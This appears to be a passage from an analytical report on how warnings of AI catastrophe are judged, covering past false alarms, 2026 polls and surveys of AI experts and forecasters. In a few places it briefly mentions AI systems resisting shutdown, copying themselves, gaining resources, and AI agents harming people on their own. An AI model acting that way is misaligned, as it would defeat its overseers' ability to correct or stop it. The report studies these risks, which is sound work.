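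Neither the 88 disputed cases nor the agency's 34 case studies are a representative sample of all warnings, so comparing the two cannot show that misses outnumber false alarms. The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to a fair test in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004). He began with about thirty public warnings made between 1948 and 1971, chosen regardless of outcome, and used later science to judge which had been right. But these were mostly about ordinary health hazards, such as food additives, and their success rate may be a poor guide to the accuracy of warnings about catastrophe.

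### When prevention hides the danger

Judging warnings by whether disaster struck can also mislead, because if people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the danger later looks as if it had been small. This is known as the preparedness paradox. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh suggested that acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer had never been worth worrying about, since nobody talked about them any more. People talked about them less partly because governments had cut the pollution that caused them.

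If people judge warnings by counting disasters, warnings will look less accurate the more often governments heed them and prevent the harm. Suppose 40 of 100 warnings concern real dangers. Governments heed 30 of these and prevent the harm completely, while the other 10 end in disaster. Someone who counts disasters will conclude that 90 of the warnings were false, although only 60 were. If governments had heeded all 40 and prevented the harm, the same person would conclude that all 100 were false.

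The paradox is also a convenient excuse, because anyone whose predicted disaster fails to arrive can claim to have prevented it. Sometimes this claim can be checked. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter, even in countries that had vaccinated nobody, so the American programme can't have been what stopped it. Measurements of both the chlorine and the missing ozone support the ozone warning. The year 2000 problem is harder to judge, because the countries that did little about it also differed in how much they relied on computers. Hansen and Tickner avoid some of this difficulty by asking whether evidence shows a hazard instead of whether disaster followed, but that method works only when someone can study the hazard safely.

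### A checklist for warners

Even if the success rate of warnings is unknown, people might still learn to recognise the ones worth heeding. Richard Clarke, who had pressed the White House to act against al-Qaeda before September 2001, and R. P. Eddy, a former American diplomat, tried to show how in their 2017 book *Warnings*. They examined seven disasters that an expert had predicted and decision makers had let happen, including the Fukushima meltdown and Hurricane Katrina. They used these cases to build a checklist called the "Cassandra Coefficient", after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

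The checklist covers the warning, the people who must decide, the person giving the warning (the "Cassandra") and the critics. A warning deserves more attention if, for example, the harm has never happened before and is therefore hard to imagine, or if nobody in particular is responsible for dealing with it. The typical Cassandra is a recognised expert who argues from data, questions accepted views, feels personally responsible and may be anxious or abrasive. The critics often have money or reputations at stake, or say that the problem can wait.

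Clarke and Eddy developed the list from warnings that came true, so they could not calculate a likelihood ratio for any item on it. Suppose 80% of correct warners and 60% of incorrect ones are data-driven experts. Being a data-driven expert would then multiply the odds that a warner is correct by only 1.33, raising a probability of 10% to 13%. Some items could even be more common among incorrect warners, since cranks also tend to be anxious, abrasive and sure that the experts are mistaken.

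The biologist Paul Ehrlich would have scored well on Clarke and Eddy's checklist in 1968. He was a Stanford professor who cited data on population and food and felt a duty to speak out. In *The Population Bomb* he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines did occur, but not on that scale. Until someone tests the checklist on old warnings, with the outcomes hidden from the scorers, it is better used as a list of bad reasons for dismissing someone than as a measure of whether that person is right. Clarke and Eddy also recommend watching a possible danger closely and spending heavily only if the signs get worse, which is sensible even if the checklist doesn't work.

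### The argument from failed predictions

Many people use the record in a simpler way. They point out that predictions of doom have always failed, and conclude that warnings about AI will fail too. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. People have often predicted catastrophes.
2. Nearly all of these predictions were false.
3. The warning about AI is a prediction of the same kind.
4. Nothing else about it makes it much more likely to be true than the others.
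5. So it is probably false.

The argument is valid, and its first premise is plainly true. The second is less certain. When a disaster is averted, the prediction of it looks like a failure, and nobody would survive to confirm a correct prediction of human extinction. If "catastrophe" includes events that kill millions, some predictions have come true. In 1919, for example, the French marshal Ferdinand Foch reportedly called the Treaty of Versailles an armistice for twenty years. Still, people have announced the end of the world many times, and it is reasonable to start out sceptical of the next announcement.

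The blogger Scott Alexander criticized a weak version of the argument that past false alarms discredit new warnings in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024). He was answering a thread in which someone noted that people had once feared coffee and suggested that fears about AI were equally silly. Alexander replied that people have also feared things that did happen, so one example proves nothing. He argued that using such examples as a rule of thumb would require showing that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubted that anyone had shown this. He admitted that his own side makes a similar move. For example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That story shows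 only that experts are sometimes wrong about what is impossible.

Alexander's reply answers the coffee thread, but a critic who had counted a fair sample of warnings would have a stronger argument. Critics can also point to people who give the same warning repeatedly. Alexander addressed this in a second essay, released by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) in December. In it, a doctor tells a patient that an experimental drug may not be safe at 100 milligrams. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor says the same at 250 and at 500, and the patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 and dies. Alexander argues that saying a danger might arrive now is different from predicting that it will.

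But safe doses are still evidence. Suppose the doctor is 90% sure that some dose up to 1,000 milligrams is lethal, and thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie in each of ten 100-milligram steps. The patient raises the dose one step at a time.

| Safe steps so far | Chance that a lethal dose lies ahead | Chance that the next step kills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% |

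With each safe step, the doctor should become less sure that the drug is dangerous at all, but more worried about the next step. She is right to object more strongly even though, as the patient says, her general theory has lost support. This holds only if she has a definite range of dangerous doses in mind. If she would give the same warning at any dose, no number of safe doses could count against her, and her warnings would carry little information about where the danger lies.

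### Prophecy and the choice of comparison

A more serious version of the argument compares AI warnings with religious prophecy. In "Apocalyptic AI" (2008), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, described how ancient Jewish and Christian writers expected history to end, a perfect world to replace it and the faithful to receive glorious new bodies. He found the same pattern among popular writers on robotics, who expect people to upload their minds into machines and live in a virtual paradise. Critics argue that every prophecy that set a date for the end of the world has failed, so people should distrust a claim that follows the same pattern unless its supporters can show how it differs.

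The books Geraci studied mainly promised salvation rather than warning of harm. Resemblance to prophecy is also weaker evidence against a warning than it seems, because any warning of human extinction will sound apocalyptic, even a true one. Evidence that people believed in AI catastrophe because it satisfied a religious need would be stronger, since they might then have believed in it whether or not it was true.

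Some critics make a better point by contrasting the track record of AI researchers with that of climate scientists, who also warn of disaster but have made smaller predictions that others could check. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 old projections of global warming with observed temperatures and found that 10 matched. AI researchers have a history of promising too much. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that the field had disappointed its own members, and Japan's expensive Fifth Generation computer project ended quietly in 1992. But those failed predictions were about how soon machines would become capable, not what very capable machines would do.

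The dispute therefore depends on the third premise, the choice of reference class. People who group AI warnings with prophecies of the end of the world will find no successes in that class. Another possible class is scientists' warnings about their own fields, a short list made up of the atomic bomb, ignition of the atmosphere, recombinant DNA and mirror life. One of these warnings was a clear success, one was a clear failure, and two are harder to score. A third possible class is new technologies in general. Nearly all of them have caused no catastrophe, but few of their inventors warned of one.

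AI warnings share some features with each of these classes, so no single class is the correct one. Broad classes have less in common with AI, while narrow ones have too few members to give a reliable rate. Any class gives only a starting probability. A hearer who finds that 1 in 50 comparable warnings came true should start at about 2%, which may already justify a cheap precaution, and then look at the evidence specific to AI. People can guard against picking a class to suit a conclusion they have already reached by deciding which warnings belong in it, and how to score them, before looking up how they turned out.

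## Surveys and message tests on warnings of AI catastrophe

In mid-September 2026, days after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Some 17% said this was almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reports that another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none.

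Other pollsters asked similar questions over the following month. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In an October Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

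A writer who wants to say how many Americans believe the warning could quote 17%, 33% or 73%, and each figure would be genuine.

### How the question changes the answer

Polls from earlier in 2026 help explain the range. In a spring poll by YouGov (2026), 45% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, an online magazine, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

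| What respondents said | Pollster, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI is almost certain to destroy humanity | Public First, September | 17% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June | 27% |
| There is a high risk of extinction | Ipsos, October | 33% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, March–April | 45% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Public First, September | 63% |
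| Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September | 73% |

The share of respondents who agree mostly rises as the claim gets weaker. Respondents had to be nearly sure of disaster to be among the 17%, but needed only some concern about a possible threat to be among the 73%. High figures for concern are compatible with low figures for belief, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may well be concerned but would still say no if asked whether extinction was likely.

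People also take words such as "moderate" to mean different probabilities. Public First offered no option between a moderate risk and a very small one, so someone who thought the chance was about 5% could have chosen either. Results also depend on whether a poll offers a "not sure" option. In YouGov's spring poll, 18% chose it, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Excluding YouGov's undecided respondents raises its figure from 45% to 55%, which narrows the gap with Quinnipiac by about a third.

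In another survey, YouGov found that 41% of respondents were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so this figure should be at least as high as the 45% for AI alone. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it resembles the mistake that Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made when they rated a detailed scenario as more likely than a broader one that included it.

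Small percentages from online panels of volunteers can mislead because some people answer carelessly or as a joke. Mercer, Kennedy and Keeter reported in 2024 that 12% of adults under 30 in one such sample claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Public First polled online, so some of its 17% may not have meant what they said. Ipsos recruits its panel by random sampling, which makes its 33% more trustworthy, though nobody knows what probability its respondents meant by "high risk".

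### Whether concern has grown

YouGov has repeatedly asked people since April 2023 how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", so its polls can show a trend. The first poll, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), had 20,810 respondents, and YouGov repeated the question that November. The later figures come from MarketingProfs, YouGov (2025) and the spring 2026 poll.

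| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Concern fell by about 10 points between spring 2023 and late 2024, then climbed back to where it started. The later polls have about 1,100 respondents each and a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so the fall and the recovery are probably real, but the difference between 46% and 45% is too small to be meaningful. A series that starts in late 2024 shows a steep rise, even though concern has only returned to its 2023 level.

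Minor changes to the question don't seem to explain this. In April 2023 YouGov also tried a different wording and order, and the share who were very or somewhat concerned stayed at 46%. But by 2026, respondents answered more than two dozen other questions about AI before this one, which could have made them more worried.

The later increase has come from liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and some conservatives may have followed him. Liberals may also have grown more suspicious of the technology industry for reasons unrelated to extinction. The polls can't separate these explanations.

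The size of the political gap depends on the question. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in Public First's poll, 17% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. Ipsos found that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The gap was wider still on AI's risks in general, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

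Some repeated survey questions are about AI generally rather than catastrophe. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that Americans have become more concerned over the years about AI in daily life. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of respondents who said AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rose from 44% in 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. It was 53% in September, so it had not risen further after that summer's alarming news.

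### Believing a warning from people one distrusts

Quinnipiac also found that only 24% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 29% had not much and 45% had none. Since 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders, at least 47% must have distrusted the leaders while sharing a concern that some of them have expressed.

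People may believe a company leader who warns of extinction from AI because he seems to be arguing against his own interests, like the criminal in Walster's experiment who wanted stronger prosecutors. About half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them. That is about twice the share who trust AI leaders in Quinnipiac's poll, so many people seem to distrust these leaders in general but think they are sincere about extinction. Another 26% of Public First's respondents called the warnings marketing, intended to make AI products look powerful, which would serve the leaders' interests.

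Distrust of AI companies could also cause concern about a catastrophe, because someone who thinks the companies are reckless has more reason to fear one. That person could tell a pollster that he doesn't trust the companies' leaders and still think they are telling the truth about the danger.

Others may never have relied on company leaders. YouGov's 46% figure is from April 2023, a month before the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. People could have got the idea from scientists, journalists or films.

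Quinnipiac could test part of this with its existing interviews. If distrust causes concern, people with no trust in the leaders should be the most concerned, whereas if the leaders' own warnings persuade people, those who trust them should be the most concerned.

An experiment would separate the explanations better. Random groups could read the same warning attributed to the head of an AI company, to a university scientist with no ties to the industry, or to no one. If people believe the company head because the warning seems to go against his interests, he should persuade them more than the scientist does, but lose this advantage when they learn that investors welcomed the warning. If people are concerned because they think companies are reckless, their concern should fall when they learn that outside inspectors can shut a project down, whoever gave the warning. The experiment would also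 have to ask participants separately whether the speaker is honest, whether he knows the subject, and whether his company would behave safely, because people may mean any of these by "trust".

Respondents may also be worried about a different danger from the one the leaders warn about. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents harming it on their own. Someone who expects a person to build a weapon with AI can be very concerned about human survival and still think a machine takeover is nonsense.

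### Priorities, policies and behaviour

Voters who expect AI to cause extinction seem little more likely than others to treat it as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, but 25% expected extinction without naming AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. Roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction therefore made AI a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. These figures are rough because of rounding, but the difference is clearly small.

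Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI's effects in their own lives. YouGov's spring poll supports him, since 61% expected AI to affect society a lot but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. At least 26% of Americans were concerned about extinction without expecting AI to affect their own lives a lot, although extinction would affect everyone. They may think extinction is unlikely or far off, or they may not have connected the two questions. In Sorensen's terms, they have believed the warning to some extent without personalizing it.

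Many Americans also expect slow progress. In the same poll, 54% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so. Yet 26% said AI was already better than professionals at scientific research, and only 28% said it would be better in ten years. Some of these people may be failing to extrapolate a rising trend, as Wagenaar and Sagaria's students did.

How high AI ranks among people's concerns depends on how a survey asks about it. In June 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, conducted in spring 2026, AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans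 fear most* (2026). Chapman's respondents rate many fears separately, so they can report being afraid of AI without ranking it above the cost of living. The AI fears in the top ten were about politics and money, not extinction.

Even voters who believe the warnings may not find a party to vote for on the issue. In the Ipsos poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26% trusted the Democrats more and 19% the Republicans.

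Support for regulating AI is much broader than belief that it will cause extinction. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, 13 points more than were concerned about human survival. Two thirds told Ipsos that the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast and about 8 in 10 wanted it kept under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). People have other reasons to want rules, so these results don't show that they accept the extinction warning. In the Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, and 65% of it eliminating many jobs.

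The wording of the options also changes these answers. When Public First offered a choice between pausing, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing for its benefits, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Support for a pause seems to have been similar in Britain, Canada, France and Germany. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Respondents gave up nothing by answering, so the polls don't show how much they would give up for a slower pace.

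There is very little evidence about behaviour. Trippenbach and colleagues found that few people had searched online for "AI extinction", even around prominent statements and summits on the subject. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Online searches are a weak measure, since someone who has just read an article about extinction has no need to search for it.

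### Headlines about catastrophe

Critics often say that warnings of extinction from AI distract people from harms AI already causes. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

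Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, according to SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025). Even after reading them, participants worried much more about problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so their result is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the polls.

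The experiments tested only whether extinction warnings distract individual readers, who could report as much concern as they liked about every harm. The warnings could still crowd out other problems in a newspaper with room for one story about AI, or in a legislature with time for one bill. The experiments also used only a few headlines, so they don't measure the effects of years of coverage.

### An hour with an advocate

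*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied a much longer message. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions afterward. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven probability ranges for AI causing human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded.

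About 180 people attended and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
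| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These groups started with similar estimates, so greater initial worry does not explain why the experts' estimates held steady. The experts had probably heard the arguments before and already taken them into account. They may also have been better at spotting weaknesses in the arguments. But the fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.

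People who come to a talk with that title are not typical, and their average estimate beforehand was already far above the 5% median that AI researchers gave for a similar question in 2023. No comparison group heard a critic instead, so an hour with a critic might have moved the newcomers just as far in the other direction. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, and some respondents may have felt pressure to agree with him, though the survey was anonymous. Forty people who took the first survey did not take the second.

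Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They had heard one advocate, though his questioner pushed back, and an unfamiliar argument often sounds stronger before its critics have answered it. The study shows that some people will take an extinction warning seriously when they hear it at length, but it can't show whether their new estimates were more accurate.

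### Which messages people say they would act on

Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, tested motivation to act rather than belief. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages about the dangers of AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages included three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

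Messages about jobs did best overall, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method shows which messages people prefer, but not how much any of them motivates anyone. Respondents have to pick a most and a least compelling message in each round, even if all of the messages would persuade them to sign a petition, or none would. An extinction message can therefore rank last and still work fairly well, and a jobs message can rank first and hardly work at all. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups cared a lot about jobs but seldom thought of political action as the answer, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

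Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a subject. The mental health theme scored badly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero, which means people picked its other messages as best about as often as worst. A better or worse message about extinction could also have changed that theme's score.

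### Whether people can engage with warnings of extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion than their test supports. They write that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message of existential risk, partly because people avoid reminders of death.

The evidence suggests that most people are willing to consider the possibility of an AI catastrophe. Only 7% of Public First's respondents said there was no risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Hoes and Gilardi's participants became more afraid of catastrophe after reading headlines about it, so they had not simply shut the message out. Most of the newcomers at Harvard raised their estimates, though 15 volunteers are weak evidence about the public. In April 2023, long before the 2026 warnings, 46% of Americans surveyed already said they were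 concerned.

The polls are less of a problem for a weaker version of the claim, that people accept the warning but do nothing about it, because answering a multiple-choice question takes a few seconds and commits nobody to anything. Trippenbach and colleagues would predict a group like the 25% in The Argument's poll who expected extinction but ranked other issues higher. However, voters who believe a warning may stay passive for reasons other than an inability to think about death, such as thinking the danger is decades away, trusting neither party or not having been told what to do.

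Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test in 2025, before the events of the following summer, so the ranking may have changed. A campaign group could check this by sending an extinction message to a random half of its mailing list and a jobs message to the other half, then counting how many people in each half sign the petition. This would also measure behaviour.

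## Why AI experts and forecasters disagree about catastrophe

People who can't judge the arguments about AI themselves might reasonably defer to experts, but they need to know how far the experts agree and how often they have been right. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, thinks 10% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He also says that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

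### What researchers say when asked for a number

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and in journals four times since 2016. It asks how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median answer of 5% in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. It also reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded.

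AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before the alarming incidents of 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median estimate rose to 10%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The doubling of the median exaggerates how much the answers changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from one popular answer to the next when only a few people change their minds. If a few more respondents in every hundred had said 5%, the median would probably have stayed at 5%. The mean is less prone to such jumps, and it rose only from about 16% to 18%.

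Answers in the same survey also depended on how the question was worded, which is another reason to treat the numbers as rough. Researchers expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but by 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. The dates are 56 years apart, though the two events are nearly the same. Estimates of tiny probabilities are even more sensitive to wording. When the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, asked college graduates about extinction, their median estimate was a few per cent. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and showed examples of rare events for comparison, the median fell below one in ten million.

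Only about 10% of the 19,874 researchers AI Impacts invited to the latest survey replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to do so. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 edition was biased in this direction. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated how large the bias might be. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, he reasoned, the share who gave at least a 10% chance in 2023 would really be about 20%, not 40%. The same adjustment would cut the latest figure from 51% to about 26%, so about a quarter of the field would still see a substantial risk. The organizers tried to limit the bias by paying participants and revealing little about the questions in advance. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies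 now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its participants.

A researcher can also give catastrophe a high probability without being preoccupied by it. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. Among the AI Impacts respondents, 34% preferred faster progress and 34% preferred slower.

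Some expert surveys count harms far smaller than human extinction as catastrophic. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. A single bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, so someone could accept all 18 estimates and still dismiss the possibility of extinction.

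There are fewer survey responses from researchers since the summer of 2026. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 researchers in early October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

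### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

To find out why experts disagree, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 completed at least part of his survey. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. Those who did may think the danger deserves attention but other people exaggerate it.

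In Field's survey, people who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that someone could always switch a misbehaving system off. Those who expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves tended to think researchers should worry. Field calls these two worldviews "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". They are patterns of correlated answers, so many respondents may not fit either one.

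Field also asked about ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that an AI system with almost any goal would also try to survive and gain resources, because these help with most goals. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but his detailed results contradict this.) Those who knew the idea worried more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

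Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but his data give this little support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation could also arise because people who find a danger implausible seldom read about it, in which case learning the theory might not change their minds. Researchers can also accept an idea without knowing its name. About half of Field's respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, although most did not know the theory that predicts them.

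Field also tested whether reading a warning changes people's opinions. He randomly assigned respondents to read either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. The warnings included an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, and each read for less than five minutes, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. On this evidence, unfamiliarity is associated with scepticism, but nobody has shown that unfamiliarity causes much of that scepticism.

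### Forecasters who argued for months

If unfamiliarity with the arguments were the main cause of disagreement, sceptics who studied them for long enough should be persuaded. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice. Both times the sceptics included superforecasters, who had been among the most accurate participants in large forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began running in 2011. Those tournaments were mostly about politics and economics.

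In the summer of 2022, the Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants first made estimates alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then argued in mixed teams. Prizes rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. Months of discussion hardly moved either group. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Individuals differed far more than the medians suggest. The middle 90% of estimates, excluding seven people who answered zero, ran from about one in a million to 37%.

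The following year the Institute organized an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

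| Who answered | Year | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Sceptics in the collaboration | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
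| Concerned group in the collaboration | 2023 | The same | 20% |

The researchers' figures are not directly comparable with the others because they include disempowerment and have no deadline. Estimates depend heavily on the deadline. When the collaboration asked about the next thousand years and counted severe harms short of extinction, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of the disagreement about this century may therefore be about how soon such harms will occur.

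The Institute found that misunderstandings and different expectations for the next few years explained little of the gap. The two groups seem to have started with different prior beliefs. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and wanted strong evidence that AI would be an exception. The concerned participants thought that creating something more capable than people was dangerous unless somebody could show otherwise. A few months of argument produced no evidence strong enough to overcome these beliefs.

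### Being right about the next three years

The tournament also included short-term questions, so the Institute could check who had been right. In 2025 it published results for the questions whose answers were known by then. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. On three well-known tests of AI ability, AI systems reached scores that the experts had thought about 20% to 45% likely and the superforecasters 7% to 20% likely.

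This weakens the argument that people should trust superforecasters about AI because they have been right about other things. But across all subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in some climate technologies. People who forecast the near future well also did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk than those who forecast it badly.

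Even a large difference in accuracy on these questions would be weak evidence about the risk of extinction. The chance that AI causes extinction depends on whether very capable AI arrives, whether people lose control of it and whether it then kills everyone. Test scores are evidence mainly about the first. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving very capable AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 0.76% chance of causing extinction if it did. If the mathematics result persuades him that such AI is certain to arrive, his estimate only doubles to 0.76%, which is still a quarter of the experts' figure.

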